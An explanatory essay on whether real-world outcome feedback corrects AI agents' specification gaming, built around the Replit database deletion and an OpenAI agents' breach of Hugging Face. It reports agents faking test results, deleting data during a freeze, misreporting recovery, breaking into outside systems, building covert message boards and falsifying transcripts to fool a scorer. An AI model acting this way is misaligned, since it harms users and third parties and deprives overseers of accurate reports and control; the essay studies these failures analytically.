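# Irreversible harm by AI agents before outcome feedback can correct it

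## The claim that real outcomes correct gaming, and the reply

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a database connection or a payment account, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle accounts, so an agent's mistakes can affect systems that people depend on. People discover some of those mistakes only when the work is used, days or months later.

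Suppose a firm asks an agent to add a feature to its ordering software. The agent cannot get the feature to work, so it rewrites the automated tests so that they always pass, and reports that the job is finished. Along the way it runs a script that overwrites the order histories of several thousand customers. A week later the feature fails, customers complain, and an engineer finds the doctored tests. The firm can now retrain the agent or stop using it, but neither step will restore the order histories.

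The doctored tests are a case of specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking. It means satisfying the measure that scores a task without achieving the task's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly anyway. In one of the paper's eight settings, an agent has to answer a batch of questions, but the file meant to contain one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. All the frontier models tested were from 2025, and each gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings.

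Outcome feedback is information about a task's real-world results that people use to judge, correct or retrain the agent. It includes complaints that arrive a week after the task, but not passing tests.

The harm also depends on where the agent was working. Programmers usually build and test software on a development system, a separate copy with invented or duplicated data that they can wipe and start again. The production system is the live one, and its database holds real users' data. A script can destroy a business's records there, even if running it in development would have wasted only an afternoon.

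### Why real results should put an end to gaming

The optimistic claim starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including gaming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) explains that a model that games its score has found a real maximum of the reward it was given, and that developers then strengthen this behaviour without giving the model any sign that they dislike it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an effect in this direction when they compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

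The proposed remedy is to reward real outcomes, such as whether the product works and whether the customers are still there after three months. Code that passes doctored tests still doesn't run, and nobody pays the invoices for invalid sales that an agent logged to reach its quota. Faked progress then earns no reward and the effort spent on it is wasted, so training that used to strengthen gaming now weakens it. Where nobody retrains the agent, buyers select against gaming instead, since they have little reason to renew a contract for software that fails.

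This is a good argument, and Silver and Sutton (2025) defend something close to it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They object to rewards based on "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, and propose grounded rewards instead, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They know that a single such signal could go wrong, so their remedy has two levels. At the lower level, the agent optimises a combination of signals from the environment, and at the upper level, users' satisfaction or distress adjusts the combination. They argue that a reward function that rewards the wrong thing can then often be "incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their version of the old example of an agent set on making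 paperclips, its reward would be modified when people showed concern, well before it used up the planet.

Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people revise the goals they set one another after seeing someone game them, and say it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also concede that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents work alone for long periods. They do not claim that gaming must disappear, though that stronger conclusion is the natural extension of their view to tasks with a clear final result.

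Developers can also try to correct gaming through ordinary debugging, which needs no new kind of training. They train the agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like what they see, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the usual agent debugging loop in his critical reply to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He thinks it works well today and will keep working for a while. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, is mostly about agents that oversell their work, stop early and cheat on hard tasks. Greenblatt still put the chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems within a year at about 70%, and the chance that they would virtually eliminate them at about 45%. He expects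 similar problems to persist on work that even experts find very hard to check.

There are three direct objections to the claim that real outcomes correct gaming. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that training on very long tasks takes a lot of calendar time and yields few data points. A business plan that takes two years to fail, for example, yields one data point in two years. Greenblatt has the more troubling worry that an agent trained on real long-run outcomes may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid cheating. Byrnes expects the debugging loop to fail completely once an agent plans well enough to treat its own shutdown as another obstacle.

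All three may be right, but the reply about irreversible harm doesn't depend on any of them, which makes it stronger. It applies even to an unsophisticated agent that never resists correction and learns the right lesson the first time.

### Two jobs that feedback might do

The optimistic claim is that outcome feedback can change how the agent behaves in future. It is easy to confuse this with the broader claim that real outcomes "take care of" gaming, which would also require the feedback to repair what the agent has already done.

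*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the standard mathematical model of an agent, a Markov decision process. The world is in some state $s$, and the agent picks an action $a$ according to a rule called its policy, $\pi$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. Learning from the reward replaces $\pi$ with a better policy $\pi'$ but does not change the state of the world. If the order histories are missing from the current state, they are missing for the improved agent too. They can be restored only if some further action, by the agent or by an engineer with a backup, leads from the damaged state to the old one, and learning from the reward does not create such an action.

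Feedback does help with repair in one respect, because it alerts people to the harm. The engineer would not have looked for a backup if nobody had complained. But the alert is useful only if someone still has the means to act on it.

The two jobs are easy to confuse because the second happens automatically in the settings where reinforcement learning had its best-known successes. The successes Silver and Sutton list are Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft. A lost game of Go does no lasting harm, since the next game starts from an empty board. Training environments for coding agents commonly work the same way, with a fresh copy of the files for every attempt. Silver and Sutton propose that agents instead learn over years from one continuous stream of experience in the real world, which nobody resets to its first day. Greenblatt encounters a small version of this problem with a training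 method that reruns the same task under a different instruction. He notes that developers may be unable to do this on live traffic, because the first attempt has already changed things.

Byrnes notes that after an agent has carried out a plan, the reward updates its judgement for next time, but for some plans the update "is already too late". His examples are an agent that copies itself out of its developers' control and an agent that edits its own reward function. Both actions damage the correction process itself. An overwritten order history is a more ordinary case, in which the correction process can remain fully intact.

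### Four premises

The reply is that outcome feedback may train gaming away but does not repair the harm already done. It rests on four premises.

1. Agents that game their tasks can cause serious harm on the way to the outcome.
2. Some of that harm cannot be undone.
3. People often discover the harm after the chance of recovery has passed.
4. Later learning does not compensate those whom the agent has already harmed.

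High rates of gaming do not establish premise 1, because most of the gaming that researchers measure hurts nobody. The made-up summary in the data-entry test, for example, was only a wrong answer saved in a folder. The premise requires a case in which pursuing a score did damage outside the task, and one occurred in July 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, describes how OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Greenblatt lists less serious cases, in which agents use access keys they should not use, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish a hard task, though he adds that he has met this only occasionally himself.

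The premise is only that this can happen, so one good case is enough to support it, and the open question is how often it happens. An optimist could make the premise unimportant by showing, over a large body of work on production systems, that gaming is confined to reports and test files. An optimist could also weaken it by showing that the damage comes from plain mistakes and that agents that game do no more of it than agents that don't. In the ordering example, the agent doctored the tests and overwrote the records in separate acts, so fixing one behavior might not fix the other.

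Premise 2 is also modest as worded, and hard to refute outright. Refuting it would require showing that everything an agent can affect in a given deployment can be restored, and that somebody has tried restoring it. This is quite achievable for a database with good backups, but much harder for a secret that a stranger has read. Qi and colleagues note that hidden hostile instructions in a web page may lead a chatbot to write something misleading, while an agent that follows the same instructions can run code, leak data or take other steps that nobody can reverse. Deletion, however, is not always irreversible. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, the harm to the owner depended on whether a usable copy survived.

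Premise 3 covers a different class of harm, which people could have undone if they had known in time. (When an action is irreparable from the start, early discovery can only limit how far the harm spreads, so the reply still holds there even if this premise fails.) Suppose the ordering firm keeps nightly backups for seven days. The agent overwrites the records on a Monday afternoon, and nobody notices until the feature fails on Tuesday of the following week. By then the last clean copy, from the Sunday night before the damage, has expired. If the firm had kept backups for thirty days, it could have restored the table despite the same eight-day delay.

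Gaming makes it harder to correct an agent before it does irreversible harm, because it often corrupts the checks that would reveal the problem. Tests that hadn't been gamed would have failed on the first Monday, and somebody would have looked. Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported the task as done. He found out when he tried to use the machines. He also finds that AI reviewers, which developers use as a second check, sometimes believe the misleading write-up. On a larger scale, Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator control, before a system crash in early July alerted the company. OpenAI revoked the access and patched the holes, but within days the models had found another way to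 communicate through the same system.

These cases show that delays can be long, but not that they are often longer than the time available for recovery. This makes premise 3 the most vulnerable of the four. Incident data would refute it if they recorded how long people took to notice each harm and how long repair remained possible, and showed that people usually noticed in time. A firm can also make the premise false for its own systems by keeping backups for longer than its slowest alarm takes to go off.

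Premise 4 seems obvious, but there is an objection to it. Silver and Sutton observe that a single step may be harmful in the short term and still contribute to long-run success, and for one person using one agent over many years that is a fair trade. If a health assistant gives poor advice in March and excellent advice for the next decade, the later benefit plausibly makes up for the earlier harm. The trade is no longer fair when the loss and the gain fall on different people. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, such agents maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This formula adds up rewards over time but has no term for who receives them. Giving next year's customers a more careful agent does not restore the order histories that the earlier customers lost. A developer that paid those customers in full would defeat the premise in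 that case, but the compensation would come from the money rather than the agent's learning.

The optimist's best answer is that if feedback works, the losses come early and are few, and everyone afterwards is better off. The number of losses depends on how many firms are running the same model during the week before anyone notices the fault, since each of them can suffer it before the first correction arrives. It also depends on whether the correction lasts when people give later models harder tasks. Greenblatt sees the most cheating on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and he expects that to hold for later models. A few early losses are tolerable only if no single one is ruinous, and most guarantees in learning theory assume that none is.

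## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database of business contacts that Jason Lemkin was using in a new web app. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start business software companies. The agent told him that the records could not be recovered, but he tried anyway and restored them. This is one of the best-known cases of an agent destroying live data, though the loss was not permanent.

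Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from Lemkin, who wrote about the project daily on X and posted screenshots of his conversations with the agent. The Stack, a technology news site that was sceptical of the affair, notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post of 20 July that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the post. Many of the other details rest on Lemkin's account and on what the agent told him.

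### Nine days of building

Replit sells a service that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language, a practice programmers call vibe coding. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the company billed itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a manager who had built useful software without coding skills. For Lemkin's project, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

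Lemkin started around 10 July and had a prototype within hours. After three and a half days, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he expected to reach $8,000 a month at that rate. He wrote that he wasn't even mad about the cost.

The trouble became serious on 17 July, the eighth day by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin complained that the agent had been deceptive all day. He said it had hidden bugs behind made-up data and reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of a program. He had the agent write an apology to Replit's staff, and found that the apology was also full of half-truths. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him as still fairly positive at the end of that day, because he liked the agent's writing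 and the way it handled ideas.

Up to this point, the agent's behavior resembled the gaming that researchers measure in laboratories. An agent can make a page that should list real contacts look finished by filling it with invented ones. Lemkin had lost time and money, but he could rebuild any work he had lost.

### The deletion and the rollback

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking him. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code, and it can delete data that no longer fits. The agent later reported that records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies had been lost.

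According to Lemkin's explanation, quoted by Athrappully (2025) in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent had again claimed that the unit tests passed, and he discovered the deletion only when a batch job, which processes many records in one run, failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. His post of 18 July puts the deletion at the end of the previous day, whereas *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates it to the 18th. On either date, he found out within about a day.

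Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. Replit's rollback feature returns a project to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. The agent told him that rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this for a time, and posted that he could not roll back and would never trust Replit again.

All of it was wrong. Lemkin ran the rollback and recovered his records. LatestLY's copy of the post announcing this is dated 18 July, while The Register gives 19 July. The difference is probably due to time zones, since The Register also dates several of his other posts a day later than TechTarget does. By 19 July he had his data back and was building again.

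### The 4,000 invented people

Many reports of the case mention a database of 4,000 fictional people, a detail that makes the agent look much more cunning. Some present it as part of a cover-up. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent deleted the data and then fabricated reports and user data to hide what it had done. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also says the agent fabricated data to conceal the error.

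The agent probably invented the people before it deleted the database. Lemkin described them in a LinkedIn video, which The Register treats as a list of "other errors" and does not connect to the deletion. *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (Cybernews, 2025) quotes him as saying in the same video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours the previous week and that the agent had lied to him "all weekend". He probably meant the weekend of 12 and 13 July, when the database was still intact. The deletion happened the following Thursday night or Friday, and by the next weekend he had already restored the data or was about to.

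The figure of 80 hours points to the earlier weekend. Lemkin appeared on 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), a podcast episode about the AI coding business released on 17 July, and the headline of SaaStr's write-up mentioned lessons from 80 hours of vibe coding. After the deletion, he spoke of more than 100 hours. If the video belongs with that episode, the agent had invented the people several days before it deleted anything, and they would be another example of the fake data Lemkin was complaining about on 17 July.

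The same video is a source for another famous detail, that Lemkin had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but it is less clear what he had told it. His later account on SaaStr describes eleven separate warnings against changing code during the freeze, as does the Economic Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In the video, though, he says he told the agent eleven times "not to do this" and that he had never asked for it, which fits a warning against inventing people at least as well. He may have used capitals for both. A separate written directive also forbade further changes without explicit permission, so the evidence for the freeze doesn't depend on the eleven warnings.

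Part of the concealment charge still holds after this correction. By Lemkin's account, the agent reported that tests were passing after it had deleted the data, and those reports could have delayed his discovery of the deletion. But the agent had been producing false test reports all week, so these are much weaker evidence of a plan to hide the deletion than a forged replacement database would be.

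### One database and a freeze in words

The agent could delete live records because Replit used a single database for both trying out changes and storing the app's real data. Lemkin writes on SaaStr that a shared database had never occurred to him. On a podcast about a week later, which SaaStr also wrote up, he said he had learned from the start of his career to keep preview, staging and production systems separate. He said vibe-coding apps put everything in one database for speed.

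He had a point about the speed. With one database, a beginner can describe an app and see it working with real data a few minutes later, without copying anything between systems. But the agent also runs every experiment on the real data.

Software teams that are serious about a freeze usually enforce it by removing permissions, so that the code repository rejects new changes and ordinary accounts can't write to the database. Lemkin relied on a directive file and his chat messages. The model read these before choosing its next step, and they made some steps less likely, but the agent still had the same access to the database as before, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following it every time.

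On 20 July Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit have no way to enforce a code freeze, and that the agent had violated the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database. Repeating an instruction in capitals may have made the agent somewhat more likely to obey, but the agent would still have had access to the database.

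The Stack doubts whether this was a production database in any serious sense, since Lemkin had quickly built the app in days to see what Replit could do. The loss was indeed far smaller than the same command would have caused at a firm with thousands of paying customers. But this criticism does not affect the explanation of how the deletion happened, because the agent would have had the same access however much the records mattered.

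### What the agent wrote about itself

The agent's apologies became the most quoted part of the story. It wrote that it had made a catastrophic error in judgment and "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate how bad its actions were out of 100, it answered 95. Lemkin also said the agent had finally admitted to lying on purpose.

None of this is good evidence of why the agent ran the command. A language model produces a reply that fits the conversation so far, and by this point Lemkin was angrily questioning the agent. He had asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, and its answer repeated his accusation almost word for word. The model could draw on the transcript, but it had no reliable access to the computation that had produced the command. A model trained on human writing could say it "panicked" simply because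 a person might say so in the same position.

The confession also appears to have been inaccurate. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but the project was nine days old. Gathering the contacts may have taken longer, but the phrase reads like a stock apology. The agent made the false claim about rollback just as confidently in the same conversation. Anyone who accepts its claim that it panicked would have to explain why it was reliable about its motives when it was unreliable about the database.

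The agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and had assumed that the command would be safe. If the results were empty, either the query was faulty or some of the data had gone missing before the command ran. In the second case, the usual account of the cause is wrong. Replit's logs could show whether the results were empty and why, and the postmortem Masad promised, to establish exactly what had happened, would have been the natural place to report this. The agent's talk of panic does not help to determine whether the deletion was gaming, overreach or a plain mistake.

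### How the data was nearly lost

Lemkin noticed the deletion within about a day, and he had a button that would restore the data from a saved copy. But he believed the agent when it said that there was nothing to restore. On SaaStr, he writes that this false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

The belief that no old copies existed could have made the loss permanent, because an owner who believes this may let the copies expire or start rebuilding the data. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, so each day of rebuilding would have added to the work that a rollback would erase. If Lemkin had spent two weeks re-entering contacts and rewriting pages, he might reasonably have refused a rollback even after learning that it worked.

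The Stack blames Lemkin for taking the agent at its word. The same documentation stated that rollback covers database changes, and he could have read it in a minute. Lemkin partly accepts this. He told Fortune that, with what he now knows about AI, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found out that it was wrong. But Replit was selling to people without technical training, who rely on the agent for technical advice. The mistake was a natural one for these customers, just as someone whose accountant says that a tax deadline has passed doesn't usually check the statute.

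Masad said the agent made the false claim because it lacked access to the right internal documents. This is more plausible than deliberate deceit. Many databases have no usable history once someone has dropped the tables, so a model with no information about Replit's own system could easily produce "recovery is impossible" as the most likely answer. An honest mistake about rollback still discourages the customer from trying to recover the data as much as a lie would.

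Lemkin may not have come quite as close to losing the data as he suggests. Masad says he contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, as soon as he saw the post, and Replit's staff knew about the backups. They would probably have told Lemkin to try the rollback if he hadn't thought of it himself. But Lemkin's post about the deletion drew almost 2.5 million views, and few customers can expect the chief executive to contact them. A customer who lost a small club's membership list and complained to nobody would have had only the agent's answer to rely on.

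The case is a clear example of an agent doing unauthorised damage to live data, but the damage could be undone and was discovered in time. It therefore supports the argument about irreversible harm less than its fame suggests. It does add a condition missing from the four premises: people must know both that the harm has happened and that they can still repair it. Here the agent's answer about repair almost made the timely discovery useless.

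The false claim also appears in published accounts of the incident. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reported that there was no way to reverse the operation, and the OECD's entry still refers to "permanent data loss". A count of irreversible incidents based on summaries like these will include this one, although the database's owner had his data back within about two days.

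### Replit's response

On 20 July, Masad posted that his team had worked through the weekend and had begun to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases. New apps would get one of each, and the agent would have access only to the development database by default. With that default in place, the same command would have emptied the development database instead of the production one. According to SaaStr, Replit also promised to move existing apps to the new arrangement without any work by their owners.

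Masad announced other measures in the same post. The agent would have to search Replit's documentation, so that it could tell a customer about rollback instead of denying that it worked. Replit was also working on staging environments, where a team tries out a release before it goes live, and on a planning and chat mode in which the agent could discuss the software without changing it. Masad pointed to the existing one-click restore and promised Lemkin a refund.

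Of these changes, separating the development and production databases addresses the cause most directly, because it limits what the agent can reach, whatever the agent decides to do. It also means that live data needs its own means of recovery. A rollback of the development environment had restored Lemkin's contacts, probably because his live records were stored in the development database. Replit's *Data recovery* now lists a separate recovery method for production. The planning mode is a weaker fix for the freeze problem. Lemkin welcomed it but observed that it wouldn't truly enforce a freeze, since a customer who wants the agent to work on some parts of an app and leave others alone must still rely on instructions.

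Outcome feedback served the first of its two purposes well here. A customer suffered a bad result, the company heard about it, and within 72 hours it had begun changing the product to make a repeat harder. Engineers did this by redesigning the platform, without needing a better-behaved model. Lemkin's data was restored from a checkpoint that Replit's system had saved before the agent ran the command, so its recovery did not depend on the feedback or the redesign.

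The case gives less support to the idea that buyers will drive misbehaving agents out of the market. Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it the next day. On 22 July he said he was still using it because he knew it better than the alternatives and doubted they would be much better.

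## Whether gaming, error or overreach did the damage

Lemkin's agent faked test results and deleted a database in the same week, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the two were a single fault. Premise 1, that agents that game their tasks can cause serious harm on the way to the outcome, needs a closer link between the gaming and the harm. An agent can also destroy records by mistake, or by ignoring a limit while working honestly on its task. The optimistic claim about outcome feedback concerns gaming, so it matters which of these happened.

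### Three causes and their signs

Damage is due to error when the agent acts on a false belief about the system and the action would have been harmless if the belief had been true. For example, the agent might run a clean-up script because it wrongly believes it is connected to the development copy.

Overreach is an unauthorised step towards the assigned goal. Suppose an agent has to move a file but lacks permission, so it uses an administrator's password that it finds in another folder. The file ends up where the user wanted it. An incident looks like overreach when the agent's instructions or its own reasoning stated the limit, and the agent still crossed it to advance the real task.

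Specification gaming is the pursuit of the score itself, so a gaming agent's behaviour depends on how someone will judge its work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested for this in two of their test settings. In one, a customer service agent has to end each chat with a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. A merely forgetful agent would leave it out equally often for both. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. The researchers checked whether it hid a colleague's recommendation of a rival email assistant more often than a recommendation of a rival Slack assistant.

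One action can show more than one of these signs, because what an agent believed, what it had permission to do and what it was trying to achieve are separate facts. Some authors also use the terms differently. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines overreach as any step that an agent knowingly took beyond its intended scope, whatever its aim. This broader definition includes cases where the agent overreached as a way of gaming.

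### What the test says about Replit

The invented contacts and false test reports look like gaming. This isn't certain, since a language model may also write "all tests passed" because that sentence often follows a code change. But the fakes that Lemkin described all made the work look better than it was, and honest mistakes would probably have made it look worse sometimes.

Gaming is an unlikely explanation for the deletion, because an empty database makes an app look broken, which probably wouldn't please Lemkin or pass a test. Overreach fits better, because the agent ran a command that developers commonly use while building an app, despite a written instruction to change nothing without permission. Error fits too, since the agent may not have expected a command that updates a database's structure to remove the records. The agent could have both ignored the instruction and misjudged what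 the command would do. Gaming would become a serious candidate only if Replit's logs showed that the agent ran the command to get some failing check to pass.

An optimist can object that Replit, the most famous case of an agent destroying data, does not belong in an argument about gaming, because an agent that had never faked anything might have run the same command. The objection is correct about the deletion, so Replit does not support premise 1.

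The case also shows that gaming can delay the discovery of damage it did not cause, because an agent that habitually makes false reports of success will also make them after an accident. The delay may have been small for Lemkin, who found out within about a day, and honest tests would have exposed the deletion only if they read the live tables. But a customer who relied on such reports for a month would have lost much more time. This supports premise 3, about late discovery.

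Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR selected many of the incidents because they were interesting, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how often agents that exceed their limits also lie about it. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. False reports are most harmful to people who, like Lemkin, have little other information about what the agent did.

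### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a much better case for Premise 1. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its production systems while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to build a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

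Two detailed accounts appeared in August: OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and Greenblatt wrote the second. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts.

Agents began misusing OpenAI's internal server for software packages on 8 May, during training. An agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the links it was given, tried to reach the internet through the server, and left a file there. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the server as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity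 to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had therefore received warnings before the server crashed on 4 July. The company replaced the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and the attack began in earnest the next morning. Once they could run code on Hugging Face's machines, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several clusters. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

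Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led its staff to find stolen Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

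### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find the solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's explanation fits better with what the agents already knew. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they had to exploit did not give access to the flag, so a stolen solution would have been of little use. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

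The agents had also worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They did not submit any because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on 9 July and received full marks.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, so they labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When METR asked for each agent's main motive, the split was about 60% for the scorer and 30% for solutions or records. These figures are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and GPT-5.6 Sol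 had itself taken part in the attack. But Premise 1 does not depend on the exact proportions, because stealing an answer and fooling a scorer are both ways to get the marks without doing the task.

By the signs above, this was gaming. The agents made an error about the scorer, but not about their permissions. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The narrower sense of overreach doesn't fit well either, because many of these agents had concluded that their task was impossible and still wanted credit for it.

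The agents shared the aim of beating the scorer, and some put it ahead of their own scores. They ended their own runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, to test a trick that might help the others. The labels also list helping other agents as a motive for 21 of the 100.

Premise 1 requires only that gaming can cause serious harm, and this attack reached Hugging Face's production systems, outside the laboratory. It is still reasonable to object that the attack arose in a laboratory test, with safeguards off and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its commercial products. If that result holds up, such attacks should be much rarer in ordinary use.

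OpenAI's review of the research model's training also supports the idea that rewards strengthen gaming. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

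### What the breach left behind

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and put parts of it in public repositories. The damage was mostly loss of secrecy, but the agents could have done worse. METR describes one agent that had a key it could have used to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen credentials.

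The companies could reverse some of this. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and an agent's proposed change to a private repository never reached the released code. But neither company can recall copies that strangers may have made while the private data was public. Hugging Face also had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

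On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI had to rebuild the compromised cluster. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. This should keep the research model from attacking anyone else, but Hugging Face's private data had already left its servers.

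The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified what a command did or returned. The cases it found were small, obvious trials. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely mentioned human investigators. But a forged record would mislead a human just as well. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with METR's discovery of altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

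### How often agents game their tasks

The breach shows that gaming can harm outsiders, but a single event cannot show how often agents game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide some of the most systematic measurements. Besides the customer service, email and data-entry settings, their study includes one in which a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. The agent's inbox contains several invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague, and the agent has gamed if it logs enough sales to reach the quota. In two coding settings, the tests include one that expects a wrong answer, so code that passes every test counts as gaming. In two multiple-choice settings, the model learns that a wrong answer or a bad action will score well.

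Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. Average rates across models were highest in the easier coding setting, the sales setting and the multiple-choice setting with wrong answers. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of gaming in coding by an average of 301% in relative terms, compared with 43% in the other settings. Giving a model more room to reason also tended to increase gaming, but only weakly and not in every setting.

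Simple instructions helped a great deal in some settings. Telling models to skip any item they could not do cut the rate of made-up answers in the data-entry setting to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Explicitly banning the logging of invalid sales brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero. The coding settings improved less. The researchers warn that explicit bans would probably work less well in real use, where developers cannot list every possible trick in advance.

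None of the eight settings involves lasting harm. Language models play the customers, the companies are fictional, and no one outside the test relies on the results. The sales setting comes closest, because a false sale at a real firm could lead to a wrong delivery or an undeserved commission, but the firm could usually cancel the delivery and reclaim the commission. The study also leaves out long tasks, which give an agent more time to reach systems outside its assignment. Its rates measure how readily models game when gaming is easy and harmless. To estimate a rate of damage from them, one would also need to know how often gaming takes an agent near something it can break.

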